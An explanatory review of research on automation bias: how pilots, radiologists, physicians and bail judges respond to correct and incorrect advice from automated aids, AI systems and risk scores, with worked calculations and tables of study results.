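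Shutting down the engine may have been a reasonable decision. If ignoring a real fire would be 20 times as harmful as shutting down a good engine, shutting down is the better choice whenever the chance of a real fire is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A pilot who sees a fire warning could reasonably think the chance is higher than that, even when the other indicators look normal.

However, the pilots do not seem to have reasoned this way. When they described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember other signs of fire that had never appeared. A pilot who knowingly acts on a doubtful warning will keep watching for evidence that it was false, but one who believes several instruments agree has no reason to. The false memories also mean that researchers cannot rely on asking experts whether they checked a machine's advice. They need a record of what each person looked at or opened.

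Sarter and colleagues reported in 2007 that pilots often failed to grasp a change in the automation's mode even when they had looked directly at the display that indicated it. A record of eye movements can therefore mislead researchers about what a pilot has understood. Looking at a reading without taking it in is a third possible explanation of commission errors, besides the two Skitka tested.

In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues published an experiment with two-person crews of professional pilots. Crews again shut down the engine and remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Two crews left it running, and both knew that no other indicator had confirmed the warning. Automation bias thus persisted with a second trained pilot present. But the experiment had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot reduced errors. The student study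 did include people working alone, but the second crew member in its pairs was a stand-in.

In the 1998 experiment, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern in the data afterwards, and it does not show that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. On this evidence, an airline should not expect much change from just announcing that its pilots are responsible for checking the automation.

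### Students, professionals and newer studies

Professionals also detect fewer problems when a machine helps them look. Galster and Parasuraman found in 2001 that pilots were less likely to notice engine malfunctions with automated support than without it. Metzger and Parasuraman found the same in 2005 for air traffic controllers watching for conflicts between aircraft. These results make it unlikely that inexperience or boredom alone caused the omission errors in the first student experiment.

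Some evidence suggests that experts are less vulnerable to automation bias in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined research on AI systems that explain their output. Five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. Four more, all of experts doing tasks that suited their work, found none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

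Professional pilots had every incentive to take an engine fire seriously, yet they followed the false warning. They may have done so because an emergency leaves little time for review, whereas someone analysing data can usually stop and look again. They may also have learned from experience to follow fire warnings, which are seldom false in actual flight. The survey is therefore more reassuring about unhurried work with an aid whose weaknesses are known than about rare failures of an aid that people trust.

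Recent simulator studies with professional pilots have focused on newer kinds of assistance. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 32 pilots handle diversions to another airport, and compared AI recommendations with support that continued throughout the decision. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes an experiment that the German Aerospace Centre ran in September and October 2025. Twenty-one commercial pilots flew three phases of flight, once with an AI assistant and once without, while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their decisions.

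The assistant in the German experiment followed radio instructions from air traffic control, supported decisions during the cruise and helped to prepare the landing. The researchers hope to learn how far such a system could support a pilot flying an airliner alone for part or all of a flight. The eye-tracking data may show whether pilots look at their other instruments less when the assistant is on. To learn what pilots do when the assistant is wrong, the researchers would have to insert deliberate errors, and the published description mentions none.

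In Skitka's laboratory study of student pairs, adding a second student who was doing multiplication did not reduce errors. This is not evidence that planes can safely fly without a second pilot, because a trained co-pilot has many other duties, including taking over if the first pilot falls ill.

### Events that the machine does not mention

For forecasting, the most important result is that people stop looking for problems the machine does not flag. This is partly reasonable. Suppose a fault occurs in 20 of every 100 periods, and an aid flags 94% of faults and never gives a false alarm. It will give no warning in about 81 of the 100 periods, and only about one of those will contain a fault. The absence of a warning therefore reduces the chance of a fault from 20% to about 1.5%.

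The calculation works only for events that the aid can detect. A model that forecasts fog from temperature, humidity and wind takes in no data on wildfire smoke, which can also close an airport. Its forecast of a clear morning is therefore evidence against fog but not against smoke. A meteorologist who starts with the model's output and asks whether it looks right may never consider smoke.

Checking is also harder for a forecaster than it was for the students, who could glance at a gauge that was always accurate. A forecaster has to search through scattered and uncertain evidence, and learns the answer only after the event. But forecasters often have hours to think, while the students had 10 seconds. The students' miss rate of 41% therefore does not predict how often a forecaster will overlook something. A forecasting office can measure its own rate by comparing forecasters with and without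 the model's output on past cases decided by an event the model does not cover.

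## What doctors do with correct and incorrect machine advice

Doctors who read medical images can make the same two errors as the students in Skitka's flight task. They can accept a program's wrong finding, or overlook something because the program did not flag it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how far wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists received ten correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong.

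Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category. Radiologists use this standard scale to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the rating helps decide whether a woman returns to routine screening, comes back early for another look or has a biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for three levels of experience:

| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
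|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still in fewer than half the cases. A hospital that tested its staff only on images the program reads correctly would therefore miss this large difference.

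A suggestion accompanied every mammogram, so the experiment does not show what each radiologist would have decided alone. Some would have chosen a wrong category anyway. Choosing a wrong category also does not always mean missing a cancer. The readings did not affect patients, and wrong suggestions were far more common than in products that hospitals use. The figures are good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced radiologists, but they are a poor estimate of how often this happens at work.

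In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were false and pointed to harmless variations in the shape of a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

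With nine readers in three groups, each of these results depends on a few people. The most experienced readers resisted wrong marks on brain scans better than wrong ratings on mammograms, plausibly because the marks are easier to check. A reader who knows the usual variations of the brain's arteries can recognise one at the marked spot, but a mammogram's BI-RADS category is a matter of degree, and a reader may see nothing on the image that clearly shows a suggestion to be one step too high or too low.

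### Cancers that the program does not mark

Long before the current AI systems, radiologists read mammograms with computer-aided detection programs, which mark suspicious areas. Alberdi, Povyakalo and their colleagues found that when such a program failed to mark a cancer, the people reading the mammograms missed cancers too. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that several studies had shown that adding computer-aided detection could make radiologists perform worse.

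A recent eye-tracking study, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found the same problem with AI. Ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast-screening programme read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers fixed their eyes less often and for less time on cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. At least some of these omission errors therefore came from looking less, unlike those of the pilots who looked at a display without grasping what it indicated. Readers also spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. It makes sense to spend longer where there is more to check, but the images without prompts, where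 any cancer the program has missed will be, then get the least scrutiny.

The study was small and included many more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. The Swedish MASAI trial tested radiologists working with AI in routine screening. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

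MASAI also provides a check on omission errors. If the AI had caused radiologists to overlook many cancers they would otherwise have found, more women should have been diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI-supported reading may still have missed some cancers that two radiologists would have found, but the extra cancers it found seem to have at least made up for those misses.

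Doctors also benefited from machine advice in a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when a program marked suspicious spots during the examination, and in 40.4% without this help. In both settings, the program marks a place that the doctor can easily check by looking there.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A diagnosis from a language model is harder to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that evaluating one takes much the same reasoning as making one independently. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI could evaluate such diagnoses.

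The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional sources and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

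Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant belonged to, scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the seeded errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% in the group with errors.

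These averages include the three cases without seeded errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points on the cases with seeded errors, and physicians given the wrong recommendations would still have got roughly 62% of those diagnoses right. That would mean they often recognised or ignored a wrong recommendation, but far from always. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure how much the course helped.

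Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have lowered the scores. A textbook with three wrong entries might have lowered them as much, and that would not be automation bias. To test whether the source mattered, the trial would have needed another group that received the same recommendations, including the errors, but believed they came from a human specialist.

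The comparison group received ChatGPT's own recommendations in all six cases, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect help that the other group lacked in three of them. Measuring how much worse the wrong advice was than no advice would require a comparison with unaided physicians.

In another experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. The label on the advice also made little difference in the survey of West Point cadets. The objection is therefore probably right about the psychology. But that does not make the errors less dangerous, because a language model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of doctors, while a mistaken colleague misleads only a few.

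Wrong advice can also make doctors more certain. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI system. When the output was right, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% in one set of cases. When it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct decisions about what to do next fell by 29 points, yet the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

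These doctors answered first without the AI, so the fall in accuracy can only come from changed decisions. The rise in confidence matters because doctors who become surer of a wrong diagnosis have less reason to send the patient to a specialist. Qazi and colleagues have since tested on-screen nudges to reduce over-reliance.

### Patients whose recovery contradicts the AI

In these experiments, doctors decided each case without learning the outcome. A practising doctor often finds out whether a patient got better, and might gradually notice that an AI system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 self-reported physicians recruited through the online platform Prolific.

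In the first experiment, 105 participants decided whether to treat 60 invented patients with an invented disease. Participants read that the treatment was still in development and had not yet been proven to work. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as having low sensitivity. Immediately after each decision, participants learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since patients with either label had a 70% chance of recovery with the treatment and a 20% chance without it.

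Participants treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between 70% and 20%, but they averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The labels led them to withhold a useful treatment from many patients and to believe that it worked much better in the "high" group.

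The participants' own decisions made the AI look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients. Someone who counted recoveries would conclude that the labels were accurate, although the difference arose because more "high" patients had been treated. To discover the error, a participant had to compare the treated patients in the two groups.

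The second experiment had 118 new participants and used a treatment that had no effect. 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct rating was 0. Participants treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" patients, and gave the treatment average ratings of 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

They had seen few untreated patients, whose outcomes could have corrected the first of these ratings. A typical participant treated 23 or 24 of the "high" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and left only six or seven untreated, of whom four or five recovered. To learn that patients do just as well without a treatment, a doctor has to withhold it from enough of them, and the AI's label discouraged withholding it.

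Neither experiment included participants who worked without labels, so the belief in a useless treatment cannot be attributed entirely to the AI. Vinas and colleagues explain that people readily form such beliefs when most patients recover anyway. The labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. But the team had found the same pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users, in a study that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI. As in the debate over Qazi's trial, the participants may have been deferring to a classification rather than to a machine.

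Some deference was also reasonable. The participants knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them how well the AI had performed in tests. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would make the recovery rates differ by at least ten percentage points about half the time. A participant who assumed that the developers had tested the AI on thousands of patients could sensibly have trusted its labels more than the evidence from 60 cases. Even the useless treatment had some apparent support, because "highly sensitive" implies that the treatment has an effect.

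Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI might have been a sensible response to uncertainty, but argue that the effectiveness ratings should have reflected recoveries more closely. They also warn against applying the results directly to clinics, where doctors know the patient's history and have more than two options. Even so, a hospital should not assume that doctors will learn from experience that a risk score is faulty. When a prediction affects who receives treatment, someone has to compare outcomes among patients who received the same treatment.

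### Doctors who accept right advice and doctors who ignore it

Doctors' willingness to follow advice is useful when the advice is good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The patient had felt unusually tired and short of breath after a walk but did not think it was a big deal. Half the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script.

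The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment, using any source except a language model. After each answer, they received help from GPT-4 and could revise their choice. For the first two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they could chat with the model. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Overall, the number of wrong answers fell by two-fifths.

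Much of the gain came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days. No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. GPT-4 also had an advantage because the researchers described the abnormality on the heart tracing in words, while the physicians had to spot it on an image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality.

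The experiment measured what physicians do with mostly good advice, so it does not conflict with the experiments on wrong advice. A doctor who readily changes an answer will do better with good advice and worse with wrong advice. The same model could have given both kinds. When Goh and colleagues repeated their first question in May 2024, the newer version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, the mistake that most of the physicians had already made.

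In other studies, doctors gained very little from access to a model more accurate than they were. Goh also led a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with conventional resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

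Under-reliance also occurs in working clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a system used in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinicians ignored many recommendations that would have helped. In a parallel study, they reported losing confidence in the tool when its responses did not fit the situation. Similarly, some people in Dietvorst's experiments abandoned a statistical model after seeing it make errors. A few poor recommendations can thus do harm even if clinicians reject all of them, because the clinicians may then pay less attention to the good ones.

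Dermatologists seem particularly reluctant to rely on AI. In 2025, Küper and colleagues reported that the 223 dermatologists in their study relied on it little. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, found that 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. About 30% thought that an AI system should match the best-performing dermatologist before being used for diagnostic support, which would rule out a system that was better than most dermatologists but worse than the best one. However, the survey recorded opinions, which can be a poor guide to how doctors respond to actual advice. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither attitudes to AI nor the AI's perceived reliability significantly predicted how often participants gave the treatment.

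Doctors also don't always use the decision aids they are given. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial in a busy emergency department of SHAKED, a system that used several language models to support doctors' decisions. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the trial. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

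The odds that a doctor would open the system also fell during shifts, by 28% with each additional hour. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% four hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and to the extra work of using another program. Both are plausible, but crowding and the mix of patients waiting also change over a long shift.

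A doctor who already knows what to do doesn't need to open the system, so leaving it closed isn't necessarily under-reliance. The doctors were selective, and had about three times the odds of opening it for radiology consultations. But if doctors have to open an aid themselves, they may not use it when fatigue makes mistakes more likely. Testing the accuracy of sampled outputs would not show this, so a hospital also needs to record when its doctors use the aid.

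### Why junior doctors gain most and lose most

Junior doctors can gain more than senior doctors from correct advice because they make more mistakes that it can fix. They also lose more from incorrect advice because they know less that would help them spot the error. Some of their greater willingness to switch to the machine's answer is reasonable, because they are more often nearly undecided, and a doctor who is nearly undecided should follow a fairly reliable aid.

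Suppose that a junior doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly alone and a senior doctor 85%. When the aid disagrees with them, the junior adopts its answer 80% of the time and the senior 40% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Their own errors are independent of the aid's. Their accuracy would then be:

| | Junior doctor | Senior doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 85% |
| When the aid is right | 92% | 91% |
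| When the aid is wrong | 12% | 51% |
| Overall, with an aid that is right in 90% of cases | 84% | 87% |
| Overall, with an aid that is right in 80% of cases | 76% | 83% |

Like Dratsch's radiologists, the invented doctors are almost equally accurate when the advice is right but differ widely when it is wrong. In the last row, an aid that is right in 80% of cases greatly improves the junior's work but makes the senior's slightly worse, because the senior was more accurate than the aid and could not tell when to reject it. A hospital that reports only the average effect on its doctors could miss that harm.

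Evidence that junior doctors gain from real AI systems is encouraging but incomplete. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiologists in training read 112 mammography examinations, first alone and then with AI output. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings. With AI, they recognised 82.3% of suspicious breasts, up from 72.0%, and correctly rated the others as unsuspicious about as often as before. The study used expert consensus rather than biopsy as the standard for correct ratings, and no senior radiologists took part for comparison.

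Juniors do not always benefit, however. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Feedback generally improved accuracy when the AI was right, but it did not help the students with X-rays that showed an injury or disease. The AI had done well on its laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations from a hospital, which is a good reason to test a program on local patients before giving it to students.

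*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares how trainee and fully trained clinicians respond to AI advice. Twenty-one clinicians each read four real case files and judged whether the child had autism, twice with an AI system and twice without it. The system underlined relevant behaviour in the text and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees were right in 68.75% of cases when the suggestion was right and in none when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right in 56.25% of cases when the suggestion was right and 66.67% when it was wrong, so they apparently took little notice of it.

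The reported percentages imply that the trainees made only four decisions with a wrong suggestion and the trained clinicians only six. The 0% is therefore weak evidence about trainees in general, although it is consistent with the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. Leroy and colleagues also found that confidence was high whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so a supervisor could not have identified the trainees' mistakes by asking how sure they were.

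Experience protects doctors from incorrect machine advice only when it has given them the knowledge to recognize the error. Participants in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues reported more than ten years' experience on average, but none had seen the invented disease, and they followed the false labels much as the general public had. Senior doctors working outside their own specialty may be in a similar position, and a hospital that gives extra supervision only to trainees would overlook them.

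## What judges do with risk scores

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether someone who has been arrested may go home until the trial, and on what conditions. In many American courts, the judge has a risk score to help. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that dozens of jurisdictions and at least six entire states had adopted such scores for pretrial decisions, and that at least 28 states used them in sentencing. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Most of the evidence comes from real cases, so it is more realistic than the experiments with doctors but harder to interpret.

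### From criminal record to recommendation

A typical score is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which more than 40 counties use. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), the PSA's developers used 750,000 past cases to calculate how strongly various facts predicted misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They then gave each of nine risk factors a whole-number weight. A new defendant's score is the sum of the weights that apply.

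*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how Dane County, Wisconsin, turns the PSA into advice. The PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The judge receives six-level scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime. A second formula combines these with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance of misconduct. It recommends either a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, or cash bail, which requires a deposit first.

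*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city that uses its own risk score. Defendants receive 0 to 30 points for the risk of a new arrest, grouped into six levels. Level 6 always produces a recommendation to detain, which happens in about 16% of cases. Even these defendants are more likely than not to avoid misconduct if released. Those whom judges released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than defendants released in line with it. The reported figures imply misconduct rates of roughly 29% and 14%.

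The cut-off between levels 5 and 6 is a policy choice. The same prediction would lead to a different recommendation in a city that tolerated less risk. A judge can therefore accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

Judges in the city can depart from the recommendation for any reason. The report they receive on each defendant also contains information the score leaves out, such as a description of the charges and notes from a pretrial services officer. They usually use this report to decide before the hearing, which takes place by video and generally lasts less than five minutes.

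### Outcomes that nobody sees

A detained defendant cannot miss a hearing or commit a crime outside jail, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The mammography experiments did not have this problem, because a biopsy or later images could confirm the correct answer in every case.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them commit misconduct. A formula would also release 80. The judge released 70 of those, 9 of whom committed misconduct, and detained the other 10. The formula's total would be 9 if all 10 had behaved, which is better than the judge's 12, and 19 if all 10 had committed misconduct. The court's records cannot show which total is closer to the truth. With only these best-case and worst-case assumptions, Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the city's judges did worse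 than the algorithm.

Researchers can solve part of the problem by showing the score to the judge in randomly chosen cases. In a hypothetical study, a judge sees the score for 1,000 defendants but not for another 1,000, and imposes cash bail on 250 people in each group. Among those on signature bonds, 130 commit a crime in the group with scores and 150 in the group without. Because the groups were chosen at random, each contains about the same number of people who would commit a crime on a signature bond. The judge must therefore have imposed cash bail on about 20 more of these people in the group with scores and, since the total was 250 in both groups, on about 20 fewer people who would not have committed a crime. The score prevented about 40 wrong decisions, and researchers can work this out without knowing how any particular person on cash bail would have behaved.

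### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County ran such a trial. The interim data cover 1,891 cases, and the PSA's recommendation was available to the judge in about half of them. The researchers calculated it for the other half too, so they could compare it with decisions made without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts give this picture:

| PSA recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing it | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing it |
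|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 76% of cases when the judge saw it and in 70% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. It also left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged, although the PSA recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants.

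The advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall effect. It found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

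Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. For violent crime, the judge was the better choice even for someone who considered an unnecessary cash bail only 35% as bad as a signature bond followed by a violent crime.

The PSA may still be good at ranking defendants by risk. With those weights, cash bail makes sense only for a defendant whose chance of committing a violent crime exceeds 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 26%. Violent crime occurred in 5% of the trial's cases, so a rule that imposes cash bail on more than a third of defendants is bound to do poorly. A county could keep the scores and recommend cash bail less often. However, the researchers tried a wide range of weights and found none at which the data clearly showed the PSA doing better than the judge.

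The researchers also gave a language model, Llama 3, twelve facts about each defendant, based on the PSA's inputs, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors overall. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence of how a newer one would do. The model also decided alone, and the trial did not test how a judge would respond to its advice.

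### A recommendation without a new prediction

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) simulates releasing defendants in New York City according to a machine-learning model's ranking. It estimates that the city could have reduced pretrial crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in crime. The model's ranking decides every case in the simulation, so these estimates show the potential gains from better predictions, not the effect of giving judges the ranking as advice.

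In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. According to the American Constitution Society, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always complied, but it rose by only 4. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform in detail, drew attention to this gap between how such tools work in theory and in practice.

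Albright used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011, and the reform did not change how they were calculated. If recommendations mattered only for the information they contained, the new ones should have had no effect. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. The reform increased decisions not to set money bail by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases.

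Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, because the reform also required judges to consider them. To estimate how often judges had ignored the levels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Decisions there suggested that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the reform. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

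This is a larger effect than the 4-point rise suggests, but the two figures measure different things. Albright's figure is the change in whether judges set money bail, relative to high-risk cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) put the increase at 10 to 15 percentage points, still far below the 37 points that full compliance would have produced.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed official advice can share the responsibility with whoever wrote it. The data fit this explanation but don't measure what judges feared.

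Judges who follow a machine's advice more often may be protecting themselves rather than trusting it more. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) gives this explanation some support. In the study, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

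### Unequal use of the same advice

Kentucky's recommendations were the same for defendants with the same score. Yet in the 2024 analysis, Albright found that lenient recommendations helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations.

This can happen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose that two judges each see 100 low-risk defendants. The first sees 20 Black and 80 white defendants and follows the lenient advice for 80% of each group. The second sees 80 Black and 20 white defendants and follows it for 40% of each group. Together they would give lenient bail to 72 of the 100 white defendants but only 48 of the 100 Black defendants, even though a court that checked each judge separately would find no discrimination.

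Individual judges may also interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant. In a 2019 experiment, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave judges descriptions of invented defendants. Risk information made the judges less likely to jail a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to jail a relatively poor one. The judges were not sentencing real people, but random assignment makes other explanations for the difference less likely than in a study of court records.

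Ho's study of sentencing records, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, found a similar problem. Judges generally treated Black and white defendants with the same risk score alike, but when the recommendation was probation for a low-risk offender, they refused an alternative to incarceration disproportionately often if the offender was Black. The recommendations narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences, whereas early results from Dane County suggested that the PSA might widen the gender gap in bail decisions.

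Ho also found that following the recommendations reduced both incarceration and reoffending. The evidence from Virginia is less optimistic. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluated the introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing there. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but the study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Both findings can be true, because sentences that follow a recommendation may have good results while the court gains little overall if its judges often depart from the advice. Judges may also follow the advice mainly in cases that would have turned out well anyway.

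*Judging Risk*, a study by Garrett and Monahan, found that Virginia's judges varied widely in how they used risk assessment and were divided in their opinions of it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that such tools have changed what judges decide before trial and at sentencing only modestly, if at all.

### Whether a departure is a mistake

Judges have to consider what an offender deserves as well as predict misconduct, and a risk score measures only the risk. The figures on departures are therefore less alarming than they would be if prediction were a judge's only task. The clearest example is youth, which raises an offender's score because young offenders are more likely to reoffend. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people seem less culpable.

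In the 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges systematically gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their risk scores suggested. A researcher who evaluated these sentences only by later crimes would count many of them as prediction errors, even if the judges had predicted the risk correctly and decided that it mattered less than the offender's age. This is a strong objection to evaluating sentencing by crime alone. A court that considers this leniency right should not expect the full benefit predicted by a simulation that counts only crime.

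Bail is different because the law allows fewer aims. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it is relevant to the risk of misconduct. They may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a judge who releases 90% of defendants will see more misconduct than one who releases 75%. The researchers accounted for this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who released 80% of defendants was compared with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was more lenient or stricter than the city's policy, but ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm, would therefore do as well as the algorithm.

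The comparison requires an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers could make one because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, so the researchers could see how nearly the whole group behaved after release. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants.

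The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

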